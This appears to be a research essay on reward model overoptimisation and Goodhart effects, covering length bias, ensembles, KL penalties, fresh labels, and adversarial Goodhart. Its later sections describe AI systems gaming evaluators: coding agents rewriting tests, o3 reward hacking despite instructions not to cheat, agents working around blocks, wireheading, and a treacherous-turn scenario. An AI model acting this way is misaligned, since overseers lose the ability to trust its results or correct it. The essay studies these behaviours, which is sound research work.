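Actual training can do more than reweight answers, because a network's outputs share features. Rewarding long, informative answers might teach the network to include more detail or to keep writing. A gold reward makes it possible to check for this by comparing the trained and base policies' answers at the same proxy score. If the trained policy's answers score lower on the gold reward, training did more than reweight.

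Even perfect reweighting doesn't guarantee that the gains will last. Suppose a base policy's answers are usually about 200 words, but one in 1,000 repeats itself until it hits a 2,000-word limit. The longest answer will be one of these loops less than 1% of the time in a sample of 8, 63% of the time in a sample of 1,000, and more than 99% of the time in a sample of 5,000. Ideal training with length as the reward would also end up at the loops as its penalty weakened. Under the sampling rule, this isn't causal failure, although anyone watching a model learn to repeat itself would probably call it padding. A comparison of picking with training therefore has to apply equal optimization pressure to both.

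### Longest of eight against training for length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, came close to running this comparison. They started with models of 7 billion parameters, small and old by current standards, that already followed instructions. In one condition they drew 8 answers and kept the longest. In another, they used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on length:

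reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

The target length was 156 tokens for general questions from the WebGPT project, 250 for technical questions from Stack Exchange, and 120 for a set of dialogues called RLCD. The researchers ran this training with and without a KL penalty, and also trained models on ordinary learned rewards. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on 500 prompts per dataset.

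Each cell below gives the average length in tokens and the percentage of comparisons won against the original model. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the original.

| Dataset (original length) | Longest of 8 | Length reward, KL penalty | Length reward, no penalty | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (100) | 141, 48% | 118, 56%* | 167, 53% | 230, 58%* |
| Stack Exchange (203) | 249, 57%* | 252, 59%* | 248, 58%* | 257, 58%* |
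| RLCD (59) | 117, 52% | 98, 64%* | 163, 51% | 94, 63%* |

The causal reading predicts that picking answers will keep the gains and training will lose them, but on WebGPT and RLCD, training with a penalty produced significant gains and picking did not. A judge's preference for long answers can't explain this, because the trained models' answers were shorter than the picked ones.

The extremal reading fits the results somewhat better. On Stack Exchange, all four methods produced answers of about the same length and did about equally well. On RLCD, answers of 94 to 98 tokens won easily and longer ones did not, as if quality peaked near 100 tokens. On WebGPT, however, the model trained on the learned reward had by far the longest answers and the highest win rate.

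Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the model away from repetitive text, so the easiest way left for it to write more was to be more descriptive. On this account, training raised the proxy, length, partly by improving the goal, informativeness. Garrabrant's definition allows for this, but a developer who knew only that length and quality shared a cause could not have predicted how training would raise length.

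The experiment also applied only mild optimization. Picking the longest of 8 answers produces a KL divergence of at most 1.2 nats from the original model, and the reward fell once an answer passed its target length, so neither method had much chance to reach extreme lengths. Answer lengths differed between conditions, which a clean test would avoid.

### How much reward models really favour length

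Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the learned reward's improvement came from length. They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Within bins, 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT and Stack Exchange figures are rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which made the lengths overlap more, the WebGPT figure was 15%.

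Length was tied much more closely to the reward models' scores than to the preferences in the data. The longer answer was the preferred one 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack Exchange and 63% on RLCD. Yet among 8 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD. The reward models seem to have learned mostly from a small number of easy examples in which the longer answer won. When they were confidently wrong, they had usually chosen the longer answer.

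A correlation doesn't show that length itself raises the reward, since long answers differ from short ones in many other ways. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, estimated the causal effect by asking GPT-4o to rewrite answers, changing only one attribute. But rewriting changes other things too. In one test, a film review full of typos scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer began with a vowel, it also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6.

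Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the opening vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because both have correct spelling. Reber and colleagues therefore always compare a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite.

This method gave much smaller effects for length than a simple comparison of long and short answers when applied to several leading reward models of the time. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. The method assumes that rewriting introduces the same side effects in both directions, which is doubtful for length because a model tends to add material when it lengthens an answer and cut material when it shortens one.

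These estimates concern the proxy, while the dispute between the causal and extremal readings is about the goal. People could settle it by judging the same pairs of rewrites. The causal reading would be right if lengthening an answer without adding information never improved it, whatever its starting length, and the extremal reading would be right if such lengthening helped short answers and harmed long ones.

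Fokoué's proposed remedy for reward hacking could provide similar evidence. It would assign response templates at random, so that format varied independently of content, and use them to estimate how an answer's quality affects people's preferences. Random templates change only the format, so they can't isolate the effect of quality, but they would show how format affects preferences, which is where the two readings differ.

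### Rewards that try to ignore length

Several recent methods are based on the causal reading and try to remove the effect of length on the reward. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) want a reward that would stay the same if only an answer's length changed. They consider it too hard to produce pairs of answers that differ only in length, so they enforce a condition derived from this requirement. They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the training loss whenever the distribution of rewards differs between bins. They report that this reduces length bias, along with sycophancy and other biases.

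The condition is stricter than the requirement if length and quality share a cause. In the example with useful and rambling words, a perfect reward would count only the useful words. It would still have a correlation of 0.89 with length, because answers with more useful words are longer. A reward independent of length can have a correlation of at most 0.45 with the number of useful words, and the reward that reaches 0.45 marks answers down for rambling instead of ignoring it. So the penalty removes much of the real signal in the case that Gao and colleagues call causal. A second version of the method applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, which lets preferred answers be longer overall and should reduce the problem.

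*One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs of such overcorrection in some reward models that developers had already trained against length bias. In one case, a small further adjustment raised the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44. This increase is hard to explain if length should never matter, but makes sense if long answers are often better.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relationship between length and the unearned part of the reward, whereas earlier methods often assumed a straight line. On the extremal reading, length helps up to a point but the reward model keeps rewarding it past that point, so the error is small at first and then grows quickly. A straight-line correction would penalise medium-length answers too much and the longest ones too little. The fitted correction improved benchmark results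 for best-of-n and for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits a reward model's internal representation into features that should affect the reward and features that should not. On mathematical problems, the model's rewards depended less on length than those of competing methods. When the researchers added sycophantic phrasing to the data, its accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on familiar test sets and 1.1 points on unfamiliar ones.

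Some features of style are easier to classify than length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects for the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold phrases, and for how much of the prompt an answer repeats. Few people think that adding exclamation marks makes an answer more helpful, even up to a point, so a reward model that scores them highly is most likely relying on a correlation that isn't causal. Length is ambiguous because a longer answer can contain more of what the user wanted.

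### Overlapping causes and different remedies

Defenders of the taxonomy can accept most of this. Manheim and Garrabrant said from the start that the effects often occur together, and overlapping causes are still worth distinguishing if they call for different remedies, as they do for length. If the problem is causal, meaning a shared cause is to blame, it helps to collect comparisons in which length varies and content doesn't. If the problem is extremal, it helps to collect comparisons between very long answers, or to keep the policy close to its starting point. Removing length from the reward altogether suits only the causal problem, because in the extremal case it discards useful information about shorter answers.

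Singhal and colleagues tried remedies of both kinds, though not with the taxonomy in mind. Tripling the KL penalty, which should help against extremal failure, gave worse answers than ordinary training on all three datasets, with win rates of 43% to 45%. It shortened answers substantially only on WebGPT, so on the other two datasets it barely tested the effect of staying close to the original length.

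They also balanced the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack Exchange, the reward model then no longer scored longer answers higher. The resulting policy wrote answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinarily trained policy, as the causal reading would predict. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated with length almost as strongly after balancing, at 0.62, and the policy won only 44% of comparisons. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy to 53%, barely better than guessing.

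The same fix for long answers therefore had different effects on different datasets. That supports the defenders' claim that the cause matters, but Singhal and colleagues learned which fix worked only by trying it. The labels could help a developer choose in advance only if someone first measured how length affects quality, for instance by asking people to compare rewritten answers. The two kinds of extra data don't conflict, so a developer without that measurement could still collect some of each.

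## What turns early gains into decline and what fails at the extremes

The explanations so far offer four possible causes for a true reward that rises and then falls. The first two are light-tailed and heavy-tailed noise in the proxy, both independent of the true reward. The third is a change of regime, in which the reward model inaccurately scores outputs that were rare in its training data. The fourth is a flaw near the base policy, where the proxy scores too highly something the base policy already does fairly often.

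These causes lead to different predictions for four tests.

| Cause | Does true reward fall below its start? | Do fresh labels on current outputs restore it? | Does averaging reward models help? | Does staying close to the base policy help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed noise | No, and usually no decline at all | No more than labels on old outputs | Yes | No, it only gives up gains |
| Heavy-tailed noise | No, it returns to the start at worst | Only if the large errors share a pattern | It delays the decline | Not reliably |
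| Change of regime | It can | Yes, much more than labels on old outputs | Only if the models extrapolate differently | Yes |
| Flaw near the base policy | It can, and early | Little more than labels on old outputs | Only if the models don't share the flaw | No |

The predictions about fresh labels depend on whether the errors have a pattern. If a reward model overrates answers at random, correcting it on one answer won't improve its score for the next. If it overrates all answers that use bullet points, a few labels on such answers could correct its scores for the rest.

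### Whether the true reward ends up below where it started

Independent noise can't push the true reward under best-of-n below the base policy's level. A best-of-n curve that ended below that level would therefore rule out both kinds of independent noise, but a curve that only fell from its peak would not.

Some published results appear to show the gold reward falling below its starting value. In the first round of the retraining experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gold reward became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. But the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary, so a negative score isn't necessarily worse than the base policy's. Wolf and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, to which the theorem about independent noise doesn't strictly apply.

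*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) reports a larger fall. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that depended only on the number of citations, legal terms and words. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the model stopped giving answers in the required form. It gave them in that form 90.0% of the time before training and 10.9% afterwards.

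Whether this counts as a fall below the starting point depends on how missing answers are scored. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a true reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On that scale, the held-out figures imply a drop from 0.10 to 0.03, and the reward stayed roughly flat during training. Random guessing and never answering score equally well on this measure.

For best-of-n, the strongest evidence against independent noise is indirect. Yano and colleagues found that reward models' scores often vary more among wrong answers than among right ones, whereas independent noise would spread both sets of scores equally. If the difference persists far enough into the tails, accuracy must approach zero as n grows, falling below any useful starting point.

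Ideally, people would supply the gold reward in such tests, despite the cost. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, note that annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. They describe the evidence of overoptimisation in earlier work as anecdotal. The human ratings that Choi and colleagues used cover only the first 0.1 nats, long before any decline. Mathematics problems with known answers are a good compromise, because the gold reward then does not come from another model.

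### Whether fresh labels restore it

Wolf and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of retraining. They used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for studying preference training. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. Each of the four rounds used new comparisons on 1,000 instructions and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

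The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, so part of the improvement may simply reflect having more data. However, one variant used only the latest batch, which was no larger than the first. By the fourth round, it too avoided the collapse at high KL. Where the labels came from therefore seems to matter as well as how many there were, which random noise without a pattern wouldn't predict. (Wolf and colleagues ran this variant with four random seeds, compared with eight for the others.)

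They also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores during training. The distributions converged while the policy's answers were becoming more like the labelled ones, then diverged again at high KL. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first. A change of regime would produce this pattern, because the reward model is most reliable near the labelled answers.

Wang and colleagues warn that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of eliminating them. Wolf and colleagues found that some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under all the settings they used.

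Fresh labels correct the reward model but don't necessarily correct the policy. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, which leaves few distinct outputs for reinforcement learning to select from. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the most badly overoptimised runs.

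It also matters which outputs people label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model in which the judge overrates a set of rare bad outputs, and each label corrects the judge only on the labelled output. If there are 100 such outputs and the base policy produces one of them 0.1% of the time, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per draw. Labelling 70,000 of the base policy's outputs would then miss about half of the bad ones, and strong optimisation against the corrected judge would still push the policy towards those.

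Their alternative, *envelope sampling*, labels outputs from a model already optimised against the judge, giving extra weight to that model's rarer outputs. Their formula implies that, under high optimisation pressure, about 1,500 such labels would cover all 100 bad outputs with 95% probability. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with labels on base-policy outputs left the reward hacking in place, while correcting it with envelope samples reduced the hacking.

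This result is evidence against a flaw in the base policy's common outputs, because ordinary labels would have exposed such a flaw. It is consistent with either a change of regime or a flaw in outputs that the base policy rarely produces.

### Whether averaging several reward models helps

Averaging removes only the errors that the reward models don't share. If J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

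σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J )

With five uncorrelated models, the variance falls to a fifth of its original value. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to three fifths, and adding more models cannot bring it below half.

Averaging several models' scores leaves a heavy tail of errors even when the models' errors are independent. Suppose each model's error exceeds z with probability 1/z³. The average of five errors exceeds a high level t mostly when one of them exceeds 5t, which happens with probability about 5/(5t)³, or 1/(25t³). So averaging makes huge errors 25 times rarer but leaves the tail the same shape. Taking the lowest of the five scores makes them far rarer still, because all five errors must then exceed t, which happens with probability 1/t¹⁵.

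Coste and colleagues compared three ways of scoring answers with several reward models: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt from a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement.

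Without reversed labels, all three rules avoided overoptimisation under best-of-n and improved final gold reward by up to about 30% over single reward models. With reversed labels, the improvement was up to about 75%, but averaging led to overoptimisation and only the two cautious rules avoided it. Heavy-tailed errors that differ between models would produce this pattern, and so would reward models that extrapolate in different directions on unfamiliar answers. In both cases, one model's large mistake can dominate the average.

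Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same task, producing 25 reward models, so they could compare ensembles that shared their pretraining with ensembles that didn't. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. Yet when two with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time. Evidently, reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can still differ a lot in how they score the answers that optimisation favours.

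A larger reward model compared the summaries each method chose with those of the original policy. With best-of-n and the largest proxies, the win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Under reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the proxy's kept rising. This happened most often with single reward models. With separately pretrained ensembles, it happened only when the reward models were the smallest size. PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on the preference data, detected more decline than the larger reward model did. The larger reward model was trained on the same data as the proxies and may have shared their errors.

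Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that averaging could not remove. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the dialogue preference data. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although annotators had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the reward was factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

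Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result that an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that is best for the biased reward, however many models it contains.

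Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that four learned judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors, so no number of similar judges would be equivalent to more than 1.8 independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge. They prove that random errors in that reference look exactly like errors shared by the whole panel.

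Checking whether the judges disagree doesn't catch an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, their scores are identical to those they would give a better answer, and only outside evidence about quality can distinguish the two cases.

A second experiment, which had such evidence, used 32 answers to each of several hundred problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and tested every combination of five judges. Compared with single judges, averaging all five raised the share of problems on which the chosen answer was correct by 2.8 percentage points and cut the overstatement of quality by 0.107. No other rule for combining scores chose significantly better answers than the plain average. The five judges together picked a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, though about 37% had at least one correct answer among the candidates. Averaging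 did much more to correct inflated scores than to help find good answers, which were scarce because the small model that generated the answers got only 3% of them right.

Independent noise explains some of the loss in these studies, but the lists and long summaries show that shared errors can remain after averaging and grow under reinforcement learning.

### Whether staying close to the base policy helps

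Coste and colleagues found that a KL penalty could prevent overoptimisation on its own, but only at a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Combined with either cautious ensemble rule, a weight of 0.01 was enough and reduced performance hardly at all. Gao and colleagues' penalty had only acted like early stopping. These results show that limiting optimisation can prevent a decline. Since that is also true when heavy-tailed noise causes the decline, the results do little to identify the cause.

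In the legal experiment, accuracy fell while the model was still close to its starting point. On a smaller set of 84 held-out questions, it was 50.0% after 15 training steps, 44.0% after 30 and 33.3% after 45. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007. If this is an average per token, as is common for this training method, it amounts to about 1 nat over a 150-token answer. Picking the best of six answers produces roughly the same divergence, so an ordinary KL limit would hardly have helped.

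*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) makes the more surprising claim that more conservative initial training can lead to more damage in later training. The study used direct preference optimisation to train three versions of Qwen3-14B on a fixed set of preferences, holding them to the model's original behaviour with strengths of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. It then trained each version further against the average of three small reward models and used GSM8K accuracy to measure the true reward. The study's measure of damage was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

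If this result is right, it undermines the usual argument for staying close to the base policy. The most conservative version's answers were also the closest to the reward models' training data, so if a change of regime caused the damage, that version should have suffered the least. A flaw near the base policy could explain the result more easily.

The evidence is weak, however, partly because three values fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. The measure divides the proxy and the true reward by their starting values, subtracts the true-reward ratio from the proxy ratio, and adds up only the positive differences. For most of training the difference was negative because the true reward had improved more than the proxy, relative to their starting values. For the least conservative version, the difference reached about −3 million, probably because the first batch contained no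 correct answers and later accuracy was divided by almost zero.

The three runs also differed in the later stage, because the penalty there grew with the same setting that changed their offline training. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes outputs less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data. Their measurements contradict the claim about training data, and output variety was nearly the same in all three runs before the later stage. Their proof also shows that variety increases with conservatism, the opposite of what they set out to prove. The study justifies repeating the experiment with more settings and seeds, but not abandoning KL limits.

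### A rising proxy that never helped

In the legal experiment, the proxy climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward never clearly rose. Choi and colleagues' formula can explain this, because it makes the initial gain in the goal proportional to the covariance between goal and proxy. Before training, answers with more of the surface features were, if anything, slightly less likely to be correct, so the covariance was not positive and no early gain was expected.

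The proxy's scoring helps explain why accuracy then collapsed. It rewarded citations, legal terms and length, each measured in standard deviations above the base policy's average and capped at three. The reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, but Sahoo and Shenk had limited answers to 256 tokens, or around 193 words in practice, so the model reached the limit while extra length was still rewarded. Answers averaged 136 tokens early in training and 250 in its second half. The prompt asked for the verdict on the last line, where the limit could cut it off.

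This is a boundary failure, similar to the one in Garrabrant's abstract example of extremal failure. The proxy follows the same straight line at every length, as though a longer answer were always possible and always worth more. At the token limit, adding words means losing something else, and the proxy score does not include the value of what is lost.

The answers in this failure were extreme only in relation to the limit, and the base policy could have produced many of them. The cap implies that the standard deviation of length under the base policy was about 67 words, so a 193-word answer was only 1.3 standard deviations above the average. The base policy already failed to give a proper answer 10% of the time. Raising that share to 89% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.7 nats, about the same as picking the best of 14 answers.

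Sahoo and Shenk's proxy was a formula they wrote by hand, so it had no training data to extrapolate from. A learned reward model can fail in the same way if it turns a slight preference for long summaries into a reward for ever longer ones. Eisenstein and colleagues' factual summaries moved towards the opposite extreme, where a summary contains so few claims that hardly any can be wrong. In both cases the proxy keeps rewarding change in the same direction after that change has stopped helping.

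The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, or the token limit may have cut off its verdicts. It was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 held-out questions it did answer, compared with 55.6% before training, but with so few answers the true rate could be anywhere from 49% to 79%. In a smaller sample it got only one of five right. Giving the trained model a higher token limit would help distinguish the two explanations. If the verdicts returned, the immediate problem would be the limit, and asking for the verdict first would be an easy fix. If they did not, the reward would need to give credit for an answer. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 while the model's typical output scored about 1.0, so a bonus for correctness would have to be worth more than 2 points for such a short answer to compete.

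All of this comes from one model, one seed and one set of weights in the formula.

### Explanations that present data cannot separate

Among the possible causes of decline, light-tailed independent noise is the easiest to rule out, but it probably still contributes to the score inflation that averaging reduces.

Heavy-tailed independent noise could still explain some declines after a peak, especially in Coste and colleagues' runs with reversed labels. Kwa and colleagues measured tails that looked light in open reward models, but those models had different training data. Plotting each reward model's errors on the base policy's ordinary answers could help separate heavy tails from inconsistent extrapolation. Heavy-tailed noise should produce occasional huge errors even on those answers, while inconsistent extrapolation should produce them only on unfamiliar ones.

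A change of regime is harder to distinguish from a flaw that the base policy already shows occasionally. Both can make the true reward fall below its starting value, both can survive averaging, and fresh labels on optimised outputs help with both. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the lists to extrapolation far from the training data. But if 8% of answers in the 22,000 or so comparisons behind each reward model were lists, the training data contained about 3,500 of them. Lists in general were therefore not far from the training data, though lists on unsuitable topics may have been. Extrapolation explains the doubled summaries better, since they were much longer than the ones annotators had compared.

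A new experiment could distinguish these causes by choosing, before any optimisation, which outputs to label. One set of labels would cover lists or long summaries from the base policy, and a second set of equal size would cover those from an optimised policy. If both sets prevented the decline equally well, the reward model's mistake would already have been visible in the base policy's outputs. If only the labels on optimised outputs worked, the mistake would lie in features that the base policy rarely or never produces. Dandapanthula and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but their base-policy labels covered typical outputs instead of concentrating on the rare kind that the judge overrated.

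## When exploiting an evaluator counts as adversarial

Fresh labels and averaged reward models work best on flaws that stay fixed while the policy changes. They help much less if the policy can infer how the evaluator scores its outputs, or can change the scoring. Researchers use "adversarial Goodhart" for roughly this second situation, but their definitions differ so much that ordinary reward training counts as adversarial under one and not under another.

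### Rival goals, cobras and manipulation

Garrabrant counts an agent as an adversary only if it has a rival goal. The main AI example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* is the *treacherous turn*, in which a superintelligent AI cooperates only until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating. The developer wants an AI that always does what people want, and the proxy is whether it does so in training, while it is too weak to take over. An AI with a rival goal could score perfectly on this proxy without cheating on any task, so a developer who compared proxy and gold reward throughout training would see nothing wrong.

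Manheim and Garrabrant split the adversarial effect in two. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent does some selecting of its own, knowing that someone else will later select by a particular measure. They call one version Campbell's law and give it a simple model:

regulator's measure = regulator's goal + X
agent's measure = agent's goal × X

The regulator is whoever sets the measure, and X is anything that moves it without moving the regulator's goal. Suppose a basketball club picks players by measured height, and a recruiting firm that wants its own clients hired decides which players to send. X is the thickness of a player's soles. The firm sends clients in thick soles and other players in thin ones, in equal numbers. Only half the players on the list are clients, so the list looks fair, but the club will mostly pick clients. In terms of the model, the firm keeps cases where the product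 is high, because both factors are positive or both are negative. The club's preference for a high X then picks out the cases that suit the firm. (Manheim and Garrabrant say that the agent's goal and measure are uncorrelated until the regulator selects. This requires X to average zero, which their formula does not guarantee.)

In a *cobra effect*, the regulator supplies the incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Here the model is

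agent's new goal = agent's original goal + regulator's measure

In a *normal* cobra effect, the agent raises the measure by changing something the regulator overlooked or treated as fixed, as the breeders did with the supply of cobras. In a *non-causal* one, the agent only selects hard for a high measure, which worsens regressional failure or causes extremal failure.

Gao and colleagues set a higher bar, since they count only active manipulation of the proxy.

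### Ordinary reward training as a cobra effect

Reinforcement learning against a reward model fits the cobra model closely. With a KL penalty of weight λ, training maximises the average over the policy's outputs of

proxy(y) + λ · log π₀(y)

plus a bonus for varied outputs. The first term is the developer's measure. The second reflects what the base policy already tended to write, which is the nearest thing it has to an original goal. Gao and colleagues used no penalty in their main runs, so the measure was the whole incentive, and the gold reward fell in the way they attributed mostly to extremal failure. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition this is a non-causal cobra effect, and therefore adversarial, although Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effect at all.

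The adversarial label doesn't help much with forecasting here. Best-of-n never changes the policy, so it gives the policy no incentive and can't produce a cobra effect. Yet Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between proxy score and gold reward was much the same under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. A definition that counts only reinforcement learning as adversarial therefore separates two methods with similar results.

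Normal cobra effects are more distinctive. A coding agent that rewrites its tests raises its score by changing something the developer had treated as fixed, and better labels on honest programs won't prevent that. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* considers an extreme version, wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. It suggests defining wireheading as adversarial Goodhart where the agent has so much influence over the reports that deceiving the principal is easier than achieving the goal. The post compares this with executives at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose bonuses encouraged them to inflate reported earnings, and raises the question of whether the two belong together. The suggested definition implies that agents should deceive more when honest success is harder, which can be tested.

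### Search, habit and reward-seeking

A policy can come to exploit its evaluator in at least three ways, and what we should expect it to do next depends on which one occurred.

The simplest way to exploit an evaluator is blind search. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) includes two early examples from researchers at DeepMind. A simulated boat circles to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race, and a digital claw fools a human judge by hovering in front of the ball it was supposed to grab. Neither exploit required awareness of being scored, and neither does a gradient-guided search that finds high-scoring strings of tokens.

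Training can also turn an evaluator's flaw into a model's habit. OpenAI used a reward model to give its AI a "Nerdy" persona, and the reward model happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models learned to mention them, OpenAI used those outputs to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins far too often. A model can also learn a more harmful habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without thinking about reward.

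In the third case, the system represents its evaluator and acts to raise the score it receives. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their examples, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

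Højmark and colleagues' definition of a reward-seeker covers both systems that want a high score for its own sake and systems that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Only the second kind is clearly the adversary that Garrabrant described. A system that wants only the score is more like a cobra breeder, and we should expect it to exploit any flaw that raises its score. A system with a further goal might leave an obvious flaw alone, because exploiting it would expose the system.

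Models that are about equally good at finding flaws can also differ in how often they exploit them. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new types. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35%. When not asked, GPT-OSS exploited the flaws in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

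### How far search can go without a motive

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) show how much reward-driven search can achieve on its own. They built 72 simulated settings in which a model proposes plans under a set of rules. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed loopholes. They gave the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rules and the scoring rubric but did not ask it to look for loopholes. A simulator built on a second language model turned each plan into actions and scored the outcome. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the next prompt included a new rule against it.

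With reinforcement learning, the plans exploited loopholes matching 61.25% of the real amendments on average. Best-of-n reached 53.75% with the same number of plans from the untrained model. Training helped, but the untrained model could already find most of these loopholes if it tried enough times. In 20 settings that placed invented loopholes in fictional worlds, best-of-n did better than training, with 60.6% against 52.1%. Staying close to the untrained model gives little protection if that model already writes the exploits, which may be why a KL penalty hardly changed how many loopholes training found in the three settings where Liu and colleagues tried it.

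The model did not seem to know its evaluator well. When Liu and colleagues showed it two plans, it couldn't reliably say which the simulator would score higher. When they asked it to criticise its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative, though it may have recognised more. The plans mention maximising points, but the prompt had explained how plans earned points, so this is not a sign of a hidden motive.

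From outside, though, the model looked like a determined opponent. As new rules accumulated, its later plans often kept the same exploit while complying with the wording of the rules against it. Rogero describes coding agents that behave similarly, looking for workarounds after developers block their access to leaked answers. Any search that continues to earn reward for exploits will find ways around obstacles, even without intent, so persistence after a block is weak evidence of reward-seeking.

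### Telling a model not to cheat

Models can also continue the behaviour after being told that the user doesn't want it. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI models, reported extensive reward hacking by OpenAI's reasoning model o3, including on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Rogero reproduces the rates METR found when it varied the instructions.

| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
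|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The code will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The rates are all multiples of five percentage points, so each may come from as few as 20 attempts, in which case the differences between the rows could be chance. But even the lowest rate is far too high to be explained by a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

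The results fit both habit and reward-seeking. A model that cheats out of habit would keep cheating when told not to, and so would a reward-seeking model if it believed that the scorer ignored such instructions. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small one-week project, reports that o3 hacked in 10 out of 10 runs, as judged by a language model. The model showed signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. Clearer instructions made no difference, but an instruction that said more about the situation cut the hacking to 3 runs out of 10. A drop that large is unlikely to be luck, and it suggests that o3's behaviour depended partly on what kind of situation it thought it was in, which a fixed habit would not explain.

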